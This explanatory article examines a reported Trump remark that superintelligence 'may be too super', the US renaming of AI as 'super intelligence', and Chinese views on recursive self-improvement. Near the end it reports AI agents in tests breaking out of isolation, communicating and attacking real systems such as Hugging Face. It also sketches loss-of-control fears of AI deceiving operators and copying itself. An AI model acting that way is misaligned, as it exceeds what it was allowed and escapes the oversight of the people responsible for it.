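# Trump's remark that superintelligence "may be too super", and what China is saying

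## The remark and the background needed to understand it

Around the time of a summit in Shenzhen, China, in November 2026, US President Donald Trump said of superintelligence, "It may be too super." Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built it, though several AI companies are trying to. The quotation is best known from the title of a blog post, *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 21 November 2026), which presents it alongside what the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal and the heads of Chinese AI companies had been saying about the technology.

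### The November remark and an earlier one

Trump probably made the remark at a White House press conference on Friday 20 November. He had just returned from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, where he held talks on Thursday with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. American presidents normally take reporters' questions on foreign trips, but Trump did not formally do so in China, as Ordoñez reported for the US broadcaster NPR in *Trump holds press conference after meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026). An updated version of the report, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), describes little that came out of the meetings beyond a joint statement of unity on some issues.

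It is reasonable to infer that Trump made the "too super" remark at this press conference, but this is unconfirmed. The post's summary, by jacquesthibs, gives no date for "It may be too super". It does date another remark to 20 November, that Trump and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails" for AI, and links it to the NPR report. Trump and US officials use "guardrails" to mean limits on AI, but the term has no agreed definition. A line about superintelligence would fit naturally with one about guardrails, and the post went up the following day. The question that prompted the "too super" remark and the sentences before and after it are also unconfirmed.

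The phrase had already appeared on 15 October, when the Russian state outlet RT published a short item in Russian, *Трамп призвал не допустить, чтобы ИИ стал «слишком супер»* (2026), whose headline means "Trump called for not letting AI become 'too super'". RT quotes Trump as saying that AI is not artificial at all but "super", and then, translated back into English, "Sometimes it can become too super. That is what we need to watch." RT names no place, audience or question. It adds that Trump had earlier signed an order renaming AI, and had said that the White House regards anyone who still uses the term "artificial intelligence" as an enemy.

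In October Trump said that AI can sometimes become too super and that people have to watch for it. The November line, at least as it circulates, includes neither the "sometimes" nor the need to watch for it. The difference between "can become" and "may be" matters little, because the Russian verb in RT's text (*может*) covers both "can" and "may". The post's title may even preserve the October remark in its English form. But the missing "sometimes" and the timing of the post make a separate November remark more likely.

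RT's headline is also stronger than the quotation under it. Watching for something does not mean preventing it, and Trump does not commit to stopping any kind of AI in the quoted words.

In the October sentence, however, Trump was clearly speaking of AI in general, which the government had just renamed, and the joke is that a technology called "super" can be too super. Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), an opinion article, likewise describes Trump as doubling down on the September order in later remarks. In the November version, the post's title presents the subject as superintelligence. It is hard to tell whether the change came from Trump or from the title, because "super intelligence" and "superintelligence" sound the same when spoken. RT's text doesn't resolve this ambiguity for October either, because both Russian terms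 it uses are single words. Its quotation has *суперинтеллект*, a borrowing that keeps the play on "super", while its own sentence about the renaming has *сверхинтеллект*, the established Russian word for superintelligence.

### The basic terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do tasks that require intelligence when people do them, such as translating a text or writing a program. The term covers everything from spam filters to the most capable chatbots. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that is about as capable as humans across most intellectual work. This definition doesn't specify which work counts or which humans to compare with, so people can disagree about whether a given system is AGI.

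Superintelligence sets a higher bar. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the word familiar outside the field, defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that only plays chess or proves theorems better than any human therefore does not qualify. Journalists often use a looser definition. When Trump proposed the new name for AI in September, Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) objected that the term already described "hypothetical machines that exceed human capabilities across broad tasks", which drops the requirement of a large margin. The objection holds under either definition, because the official two-word label, "super intelligence", now includes existing software such as spam filters, although no existing system meets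 either definition of superintelligence.

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. An AI system would write the training code, choose and run the experiments, and draw the conclusions, and the resulting model would do the same work to build its successor. RSI is now a topic in China as well as the US. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), regards it as a critical pathway towards AGI, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (Li, 2026). He argued that systems able to improve their own development could transform research and would also create new risks for human oversight.

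An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-feeding rise in AI capability driven by RSI. RSI does not have to lead to an explosion, so someone can expect RSI, and even build towards it, without expecting one. Suppose each round of research yields a similar gain, the first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds then last 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and any number of them fit within 24 months. If each round instead takes longer than the last, because the easy discoveries come first or because computing power runs short, the same loop gives steady or slowing progress.

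Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Superintelligence would not necessarily cause it, since a superintelligent system might still accept correction. A less capable system could also get beyond correction if it had copied itself widely enough, or if people depended on it too heavily to switch it off. The worry about RSI is that it could give people less time to notice a fault in one generation of systems before that generation builds the next.

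### AI in late 2026

By September 2026 the United States and China were competing fiercely for dominance in AI, and tension was rising as Chinese models grew more capable and gained users worldwide, according to 华侨网's *离谱！特朗普：人类灭绝？我就担心中国* (2026), a Chinese-language account of a report by the US broadcaster CNBC. Many safety worries centred on recursive self-improvement (RSI), the prospect that models would become able to improve themselves.

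People inside American AI companies had raised the alarm in September, some weeks before Trump's remark, according to 华侨网. On Saturday 5 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the current speed of progress would very likely last into the stage of recursive self-improvement (RSI), and that nobody was prepared for the consequences. On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly resigned, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Reporters asked Trump that Thursday whether AI might lead to human extinction. He said he was "not worried at all" (in translation), but that he did worry the United States might lose the AI race to China, which he claimed it led by about a year. Five weeks later, in October, he said superintelligence "may be too super" and advised watching it.

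Congress was already drafting AI bills. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had announced the FRONTIER Act, which would set up a framework for regulating the deployment of advanced models. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would halt the development of advanced AI until the federal government had written safety rules. The bill's title uses "superintelligence" in its older sense, whereas the president that same month adopted nearly the same word as a name for all AI.

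### The LessWrong post

Jacques Thibodeau published the post on LessWrong, a discussion forum where AI risk is one of the main subjects, under the username jacquesthibs, and also on a personal website. It follows an earlier piece, *The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China*. Both are about how far people in China share the concerns about AI that are common among Western safety researchers.

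jacquesthibs makes four main claims in the opening summary. First, Trump said after Shenzhen that the two countries would work on joint guardrails, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, while China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little. Second, four days before the press conference, *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Party's Central Committee, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Third, the leaders of Chinese AI laboratories talk openly about RSI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls RSI "a very plain idea". Fourth, Chinese AI companies are becoming, or already are, "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled". ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and "pilled"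 is slang for convinced that something is coming and matters most.

The claims rest on different kinds of evidence. Anyone can check the officials' statements, the *Qiushi* text and the quotations from company leaders against a published original. jacquesthibs presents the verdict on Chinese companies as an impression, and adds only a suspicion that it shapes how those companies think about risk and a caution that opinion can shift quickly. The summary quotes the analyst Matt Sheehan, who calls the *Qiushi* passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It also notes that some readers may take the passage for the journal's own view, and that the article does not call for slowing down. Tang's account of RSI, which has AGI as its endpoint, fits the impression about the companies, but one founder's view is weak evidence for a claim about a whole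 industry.

### Events from September to November 2026

- 22 September: Trump tells the United Nations that US documents will call AI "super intelligence", and promises to encourage the technology rather than rein it in, as Stan reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (2026).
- 24 September: the date set for Trump and Xi to discuss AI security at the White House, according to Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, written the day before.
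- 26 September: China's foreign ministry responds to the new American term in CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).
- 26 September: Washington and Beijing agree to set up a formal dialogue on AI, with the next session in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).
- 29 September: Trump signs the order on "super intelligence", which gives regulators 60 days, until 28 November, to define the term; ChinaTechNews also reports a voluntary safety agreement on the same day between the White House and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia.
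- 15 October: RT publishes Trump's earlier "too super" remark.
- 2 November: Li reports Tang Jie's views on RSI.
- 16 November: *Qiushi* publishes its warning about an intelligence explosion.
- 19 November: Trump meets Xi in Shenzhen.
- 20 November: Trump speaks of "joint guardrails" after returning to Washington.

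## "Super intelligence" as the US government's name for AI

Trump's remark is hard to interpret partly because his government had renamed AI two months earlier. Since late September 2026, federal agencies have had instructions to call it "super intelligence", or SI for short.

### The speech and the order

Trump told the UN General Assembly in New York on Tuesday 22 September that US government documents would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. He called the new name a "much more accurate term" and hoped the rest of the world would adopt it. He also promised to encourage the technology, rejected global control of it and described a race in which "whoever wins super intelligence wins".

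The exact wording of the UN speech is not certain. Stan, who covered it for the technology news site The Next Web, found no official White House transcript that day, and news outlets' transcriptions differed in places. At least two outlets reported the phrase "much more accurate term", but Stan credits the line about winning to Fox News alone.

The formal instruction followed a week later, on 29 September, when Trump signed Executive Order 14434 after a White House meeting with technology executives. The White House published the official text that day as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). An executive order is a president's instruction to the executive branch. It binds departments and agencies but cannot amend a statute. The companies' voluntary safety agreement with the White House, also of 29 September, was a separate document, but Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive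 order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, already used the new vocabulary for it, calling it an "SI accord".

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces an order "to replace the term" artificial intelligence. Three days later, the law firm Wiley Rein (2026) described the order's limits in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. As far as the law permits, agencies must use the new term and its abbreviation in whatever they write that is not itself law, including letters, web pages and policy papers. Statutes keep the words "artificial intelligence", as do existing regulations, contracts and grants unless they are later amended.

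Agencies soon began to comply. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary standards for AI, posted a notice that it was updating its communications to include the new term. The Energy Department issued guidance on 14 October that did not require staff to revise anything the department had already published.

Officials therefore have two terms for the same thing. An agency might describe a program as "SI" in its annual report when the term in the program's funding statute and purchase contract is "AI". Dickey (2026), in *AI by any other name?*, a commentary for privacy and AI compliance staff, treats this as the main practical problem. Companies will see "SI" in federal documents but "AI" in state laws, supplier questionnaires and their own policies, and they'll have to work out in each case whether the two terms cover the same systems.

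Trump wanted the change to go further than the order does. On 27 October he promised on Truth Social to remove "artificial intelligence" from relevant documents "and everything else", and urged *The Wall Street Journal* to switch to SI. EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026) notes that he gave no date beyond "in short order" and no means of enforcement.

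A president has no general power to choose a newspaper's words, but he can penalize it for refusing to use his. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, placed the order in a series of Trump's renamings that began with a gulf and a lake. Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America in 2025, and when the Associated Press kept the old name, the White House restricted its reporters' access to events. Newsrooms therefore have reason to treat the warning that people who still say "AI" are "the enemy" as more than a joke.

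### The definition, and the deadline for a new one

Trump's order gives "super intelligence" the meaning that federal law already gives artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, which comes from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under the definition, such systems take in data, build models from it by automated analysis, and use the models to produce options for information or action.

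The definition sets no minimum level of ability, so even a program that predicts badly falls under it. Lawyers differ slightly on how closely the two terms match. Wiley Rein's summary says SI "encompasses" the statutory definition of AI, which might leave room for something more, while Dickey takes SI to cover exactly the same systems. On both readings, "super intelligence" in federal documents now includes everything that counted as AI under federal law.

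This arrangement was meant to be temporary. Trump gave Michael Kratsios, his assistant for science and technology, 60 days to propose wording for a federal definition of SI, possible changes to the statutes that mention AI, and recommendations for further executive action. Kratsios only had to submit a draft by the deadline, Saturday 28 November, and Congress would have to pass it for it to become law.

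It is unconfirmed whether Kratsios met the deadline, and no proposed definition has become public. Lawyers' accounts of the order mention no duty to publish one, so the White House may have an unpublished draft. This matters little for Trump's November remark. If he spoke on 20 November, the deadline was still eight days away, and the borrowed definition of AI was the only official meaning of "super intelligence".

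### Two meanings and three test cases

Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a level of ability, while the government uses "super intelligence" to mean a category of software, whatever its ability. Three systems illustrate the difference: a spam filter, a current frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models available) and an imagined system that outperforms every human researcher.

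Congress may one day vote on a third definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching human performance is a much lower bar than greatly exceeding it, so this definition is closer to AGI.

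| System | "Super intelligence" in the order | Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense | Artificial superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Yes, if it learns from data | No | No |
| Current frontier model | Yes | No | Arguable |
| System that outperforms every human researcher | Yes | Likely, but not certain | Almost certainly |

A modern spam filter builds a statistical model from messages that users have marked as junk. It then estimates how likely each new message is to be junk and moves the suspicious ones to another folder. This meets the statutory definition of AI because people set the objective, the program makes predictions, and those predictions affect a virtual environment, the inbox. A filter that only blocks a fixed list of words might not meet the definition, since it builds no model. Both kinds can only sort mail, so neither is close to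 superintelligence.

A frontier model also counts as "super intelligence" under the order. It isn't superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because current models beat experts at some tasks and fall short at others. Whether it qualifies under the bill is unclear, because the sponsors' summary doesn't specify which humans a system must match or how broad a "broad range" must be. If the standard is an average adult, a prosecutor could argue that products already on sale qualify. Violating the bill's prohibitions would carry a sentence of up to 20 years in prison.

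The imagined researcher is the hardest case to classify. Research requires many abilities, including mathematics, programming, planning and writing, so a system that beat every human at it would probably be superhuman at much else. But it would not meet Bostrom's definition if it were only slightly better than the best scientists, or mediocre at negotiation. It could still do the AI research that recursive self-improvement depends on, and so might produce a superintelligent successor. Much of the worry about intelligence explosions concerns a system of this kind, but officials who follow the order have no term that distinguishes it from the spam filter.

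Because of the same ambiguity, Trump's remark can mean two different things. If "super intelligence" simply means AI, then "It may be too super" means that AI can become too powerful. People can check that claim against present systems, and the guardrails would be tests of models and limits on their use. If Trump meant superintelligence proper, he was speaking of something that nobody has built. Guardrails would then have to restrict research and training, because by the time there was a system to test, it would be too late to decide whether to build it.

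Trump's vocabulary supports the first reading. He had ordered his government to stop using the ordinary word for AI and had denounced people who kept using it, so by November "super intelligence" was the term he had left for chatbots and data centres as well as for anything more advanced. His line at the UN about winning "super intelligence" counts against this reading, since it describes something nobody has yet achieved.

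The government's own website also uses "super intelligence" for both a future technology and a present one. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the home page of SI.gov, says the country is "in a race for Super Intelligence", but further down it describes the Genesis Mission as solving scientific problems "using super intelligence". That programme, which joins federal laboratories with industry, began in November 2025, ten months before the new name existed.

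Officials most likely replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI" in older text. The page's claim that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will set the global standards is nearly identical to a sentence about the largest AI ecosystem in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The substitution makes ordinary political language about a race for AI leadership read like a national programme to build superintelligence, which the Action Plan was not. The term's use in a federal document of this period is therefore weak evidence that the writers believed superintelligence was near or already here.

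### The reasons for the name

The administration has offered two reasons for the change, and they support different conclusions. Trump's complaint at the UN was about the word "artificial", which can describe something real that people make, such as artificial light, or an imitation, such as artificial flowers. The computer scientists who chose the name "artificial intelligence" in 1955, for a research workshop at Dartmouth College, were referring to intelligence in machines. But the second sense is common enough that the complaint has some force. It doesn't justify adding "super", though. "Machine intelligence", an old alternative, would have removed the suggestion of fakery without any claim about how intelligent the machines are.

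According to EconoTimes's summary, the order's own reason for the name is that frontier systems do more than reproduce or automate parts of human intelligence, and "super intelligence" describes their abilities better than the old term did. This is the better argument because it rests on a real change in the technology. But it only supports renaming frontier systems, and the order applies the name to everything within the statutory definition, including programs that automate only one small part of human intelligence. Kratsios could fix this with a definition that covers only the most capable systems.

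Kratsios defended the administration's wider approach on 23 September, the day after Trump's speech, at a UN Security Council meeting on AI and international security. Wiley Rein reports that he spoke of economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, and argued that governments should not create new international bodies that could hold innovation back. He also pointed to American work to test models, coordinate cybersecurity and give law enforcement tools against harmful uses. He was defending the policy more than the term "super intelligence", but the firm expects these points to shape the definition he proposes.

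### Objections to the name

Lance Ulanoff, a columnist at the website TechRadar, regarded the renaming as a distraction. According to Stan, Ulanoff thought the real message of the UN speech was that Trump does not want anyone to regulate the technology, at home or abroad. The speech gives good grounds for this view, since Trump attached the new name to a promise of encouragement less than a week after Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, told senators that Congress had about a year to act.

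The new name alone, however, does not exempt anyone from existing law, because the statutes still refer to AI, but a new legal definition could. If Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout federal law and defined the term to cover only frontier systems, software that ranks job applicants would drop out of every provision that relied on the old definition. A definition as broad as the present one would leave those provisions unchanged. Even a narrower definition would lift few restrictions on companies in the laws that Wiley Rein singles out, such as the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act and the CHIPS and Science Act, because those laws mostly fund research or organise work on standards.

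Some also suspect that the name will help to centralise regulation in Washington. Several states have AI laws with their own definitions, and Wiley Rein warn that federal terminology may diverge from these, from international industry standards and from companies' compliance programmes. Trump's order overrides no state law. Congress could use a single federal definition of SI as the basis for a law that does, but it could do the same with the existing definition of AI. The renaming gives Congress a convenient occasion for such a law but does not make it much easier to pass.

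Critics also complain that the label flatters the technology, which could have more immediate consequences. Wiley Rein expects "SI" to appear in solicitations, the documents in which agencies invite companies to bid for contracts. A supplier of ordinary software could then truthfully say that its product meets the federal definition of "super intelligence". Buyers who know the definition will not be misled, but many people who later rely on the product's output will never have read the definition. They may trust a prediction from "super intelligence" more than the same prediction from a statistical model.

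Specialists objected most to the loss of a useful word. In *'Super Intelligence'*, written for the military news site Defense One, Croxton (2026) described the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art". If the government uses the term for all AI, people who write about AI policy need another word for AI that far surpasses human intelligence. The space between "super" and "intelligence" does little to keep the two meanings distinct. Even the summary above Dickey's commentary, on the website of a professional association for privacy and AI governance, gives the government's new term as "superintelligence", in one word.

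Jason Blazakis argues in Talking Points Memo that the choice of the word "superintelligence" matters because it already divides people who think about AI's future. Optimists such as the investor Marc Andreessen expect increasingly powerful AI to solve problems of every kind and bring great prosperity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose recent book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect that an intelligence far greater than ours would kill everyone if people built it before learning how to control it. Blazakis concludes that Trump has entered this dispute by choosing the word.

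That is true of the name's effect on listeners, but it is harder to show that Trump intended it. He introduced the name as praise for a technology he wanted to encourage, and its definition favors neither camp. Americans who have followed the safety debate may hear the name as a warning, though the government intends it to promote the technology.

### China's response

Trump had said at the UN that he hoped the term would be used in documents worldwide, and China's agreement would have counted most. The White House said that Xi had agreed to it. China's foreign ministry was more cautious on Saturday 26 September, the day the two governments also agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI. According to CNA, the ministry "respects" Trump's switch to "super intelligence" and "attaches importance" to it.

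The two statements are compatible but not equivalent. Respecting another government's choice of words means accepting its right to choose them. "Attaches importance" is a standard phrase that Chinese diplomats use in English to signal attention without promising to act. If the ministry had meant to adopt the term, it could have used it in the same announcement. Xi may have said something polite in conversation that the White House took, or chose to present, as agreement. The ministry's wording avoids contradicting either president and leaves Chinese officials free to continue as before.

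They also had linguistic reasons to do so. The Chinese for artificial intelligence is 人工智能, in which 人工 means "man-made" or "done by human labour". It doesn't suggest fakery as "artificial" does, so Trump's objection to the English word mostly doesn't apply to the Chinese one. The natural translation of "super intelligence" is 超级智能, which is already a common Chinese term for superintelligence and the title of the Chinese edition of Bostrom's book. Chinese is written without the space that separates the government's "super intelligence" from the researchers' "superintelligence" in English, so a ministry that adopted the new name would have had no way to mark the difference.

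Jiang Yuhao, the Chinese policy analyst whose attack on the term ChinaTechNews reported, was blunter than the foreign ministry. He argued that a new name leaves AI's economic problems untouched, whereas the American complaints concern law and meaning. His argument is hard to dispute on the terms of Trump's order, which leaves existing contracts and grants as they were and does not make models cheaper to train or more useful to the firms that buy them. A grander name might attract some customers and investors for a while, but they would still have to decide whether the products were worth the money.

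## What "too super" could mean

The remark is only five words long, so the best guide to its meaning is what else Trump said and did about AI. Four readings are plausible. He may have been playing with the government's new name for AI, worried that people would use it to do harm, worried that people would lose control of it, or sending a message to voters or to Beijing. These readings can overlap, but we would expect to see something different in the rest of his record under each one.

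### Four readings

Trump may have meant "too super" only as a joke about the name "super", which he had just given the technology. If so, he should use "super" as plain praise the rest of the time, and nothing in his policy should correspond to the remark. The joke would be in character. In a speech on AI in July 2025, he complained about the word "artificial" and asked for another name. Months before the renaming, at the signing of an AI order, he said, "I always thought it should be SI, Supreme Intelligence", according to a transcript by Rev. Cash (2026), in *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, adds a third version, "superior intelligence". Cash attributes this partly to Trump's taste for superlatives, but also hears an echo of technology executives, who talk about AI as an emerging intelligence that may surpass people. If Cash is right, even a joke about AI being "too super" draws on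 the prediction that it may surpass people.

Trump may have been worried about misuse, that is, about people using AI to break into computer systems, run frauds or build weapons. If so, we would expect him to have talked about hackers and criminals and backed measures against them, such as limits on who may use the strongest models or a rule on who pays when an AI agent does damage. He could still want AI to advance as fast as possible, because on this view the danger comes mainly from the user.

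If Trump meant that people could lose control of superintelligence, his remark is harder to reconcile with his other positions. The danger would come from the system itself and grow with its abilities, which is a reason to delay some research until people can test and correct what they are building. If Trump had this worry, he would probably have said that AI might act against its makers' wishes, stopped mocking people who say so, and shown some interest in a power to delay or block the training of a model.

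Finally, Trump may have chosen the words for their effect on voters or on Beijing. If he was addressing voters, he would probably make such remarks mostly before the midterm elections on 3 November, and tie them to some protection that voters could recognise. If he was addressing Beijing, the remark would probably have come close to his talks with Xi, and US officials would have repeated it, because a government doesn't normally rely on one aside to get a foreign power's attention.

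### From "super-duper AI" to "hoax"

Trump was making this kind of joke two years before the renaming. In June 2024, as a candidate, he talked about "super-duper AI" on *Impaulsive*, the podcast of the boxer and internet celebrity Logan Paul. He agreed that the technology was alarming and mentioned people who say it will take over the human race. He also talked about deepfakes, a form of misuse, and said that if AI was coming anyway, the United States had to lead China in it. Most of what he said about AI in late 2026 repeated these points, and he again attributed the worst fear to other people.

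By September 2026 reporters were asking Trump about that fear directly, and he had told them he wasn't worried. Then Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged the industry to pace itself. *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026) reported on 13 September that Trump rejected a slowdown and played down the risks, but accepted the idea of adding guardrails. This was eight weeks before the television interview in which he seemed to come to that idea for the first time.

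On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation* (2026) reports that he pushed back that day against some of AI's most prominent leaders, who wanted more government oversight. The word "hoax" is the strongest evidence against the idea that he feared loss of control. It is little evidence on whether he feared misuse, since a person can dismiss the idea that AI will kill everyone and still expect criminals to use it.

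He went further on Monday 21 September, the day before the UN speech. Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026) reports that he insisted "robots" would not be attacking humans any time soon, attributed the warnings to "the same people" who had said everyone would be dead, and promised to speed up "super intelligence". Researchers who fear loss of control mostly worry about software that deceives its operators, copies itself or gains access to money and computers, none of which requires a body. Attacking robots are a caricature of that worry. Trump may never have considered the software version, in which case his scoffing shows less about his view of it than it appears to.

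*Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a Common Dreams opinion article published two days later, accuses Trump of wanting unrestricted development and of calling AI's critics "sick". "Unrestricted" is an overstatement, given what he had said about guardrails ten days earlier. But he had named no restriction he wanted, so the difference was slight in practice.

On 29 September, the day of the renaming order, Trump gave a lunch for AI executives, and then he and several of them spoke to reporters for about half an hour. The transcript, Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026), begins with a reporter asking who should be accountable when an AI agent commits a crime like hacking, so Trump had heard about that problem by then. He spoke more than half of the roughly 6,200 words, and Amodei, who had asked for a slowdown about two weeks earlier, spoke 110.

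### The Super Intelligence Force

On Sunday 4 October, five days after the lunch, Trump used social media to announce a government task force on AI. Its job is to coordinate federal work on AI so that the United States keeps its lead over the rest of the world, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Despite its name, it is not a unit for fighting superintelligence. Trump said it would also protect the interests of all Americans and improve their lives.

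Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. The other members Trump named are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. News outlets differ on who is in charge. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names Clayton and Ferguson as joint leaders, while *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) describes all four as sharing the leadership.

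The group is also supposed to reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The inclusion of religious organisations suggests that its concerns go beyond beating China. Trump did not explain the choice, but he may have wanted to reassure religious voters, who are a large part of his coalition.

The News International reported the day after the announcement that Trump had not said what powers the task force would have, and had outlined no specific actions or oversight. A president can order his own officials to work together, but a social media post gives them no new legal authority over companies, so the task force can do only what its members could already do. Ferguson's commission can investigate firms for deceptive or anticompetitive conduct, Michael has a say in which AI the military develops, and Clayton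 oversees the intelligence agencies. None of the four members runs NIST, whose staff test frontier models.

It is unclear what the task force had produced by early December. Trump promised no report, rule or deadline when he set it up, so it is also hard to say what would count as a failure to deliver.

Putting an intelligence chief and a Pentagon official in charge makes sense if the worry is cyberattacks and foreign spies, so the task force's membership partly fits a concern about misuse. It fits a race with China equally well, and Trump put leading the world first when he described the job. He did not mention systems that escape correction. Eleven days after the announcement, RT published the earlier "too super" remark, in which Trump advised watching for the problem. The task force would be the natural body to do that, but nobody appears to have assigned it the job.

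### "Guardrails", but no "robust regulation"

Trump's best-known softer statement came in a *60 Minutes* interview with Ross Douthat on 8 November, five days after the Republicans' defeat in the midterms (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump*, 2026). Douthat asked whether the United States should accept the risks of AI in order to stay ahead of China. Trump replied that the dangers were manageable. "I don't mind guardrails," he said, but he warned against rules strict enough to let China pull far ahead, and claimed that Chinese companies faced no limits of this kind.

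Trump was wrong about China, which since 2023 has required companies to submit many public generative AI services for a security assessment and register them with the authorities. His case for keeping American rules light depends on this error. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) also reports that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards, though it was unclear how far he would go. Until then he had preferred to let technology companies police themselves.

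On 19 November, the day he met Xi, Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. He then said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). "Bad elements" could mean criminals who use AI or harmful features of the technology, so the phrase is some evidence that he worries about misuse, but not proof. The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China. The two positions are compatible if he means guardrails weaker than robust regulation, such as voluntary promises, tests without penalties or a telephone line between governments.

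If Trump also said "too super" at the press conference on 20 November, the remark made little impression. *10 Top Takeaways From Trump's Wild, Wide-Ranging Friday News Conference* (Rosenberg, 2026) mentions the new presidential aeroplane and the cleanliness of Shenzhen, but no warning about AI. One item is headed "Super intelligence?", but it is about Trump's suggestion that he might have inherited an understanding of nuclear power and technology, because his uncle was a professor at MIT. Rosenberg also reports that Trump defended AI data centres and threatened "a tremendous tax" on companies that build them abroad.

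The White House's own account of the event, *At Press Briefing, President Trump Touts Historic Wins for Americans* (2026), has health care in the headline. The page's menu lists "Lead the World in SI" first among the administration's top priorities. If staff had wanted Beijing or American voters to notice a warning about superintelligence, they would probably have publicized it.

On 28 November, eight days after the press conference, Trump (2026) again used "super" simply as a compliment. He complained on Truth Social that Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal* never use the name. "It's SUPER, not Artificial!" he wrote, and he predicted that "Super Intelligence will always win out over Artificial Intelligence".

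This record best fits a joke, though probably an uneasy one, because in October Trump added that people have to watch for AI becoming too super. Worry about misuse is compatible with almost everything he said, but he rarely described that worry in detail. Worry about loss of control fits badly with his use of the word "hoax" and his promise to speed up. He may have been sending a signal, but his softest statements came after the election, too late to win votes in it. Those statements could still help him bargain with the incoming Democratic majority in Congress or with Xi, though neither purpose explains why he had already made the joke in October.

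### Why his tone changed

Trump's position changed less than the headlines suggest. He rejected a slowdown in September and robust regulation in November, but accepted guardrails both times. He did begin to speak of dangers to manage, where he had earlier spoken of a hoax, and he offered to work with Democrats. Some of this change may come from the questions he was asked. In September reporters asked him about human extinction, while CBS asked about accepting risk to stay ahead of a rival, which is easier to answer moderately.

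Trump has given China as his reason for keeping guardrails light. Reuters does not explain the shift in tone, so the explanations that follow are guesses based mostly on timing.

The phrase could refer to a series of security incidents in the summer. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its own models had entered real outside systems during tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Such cases fall between misuse and loss of control, because people had given the models a task but had not told them to attack real organisations.

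A president who had followed these events would have had good reason to worry that AI was becoming too super. But Trump used the word "hoax" on 14 September, five days after Anthropic's last disclosure. If the incidents influenced him, they did so later, perhaps because reporters and executives kept bringing them up.

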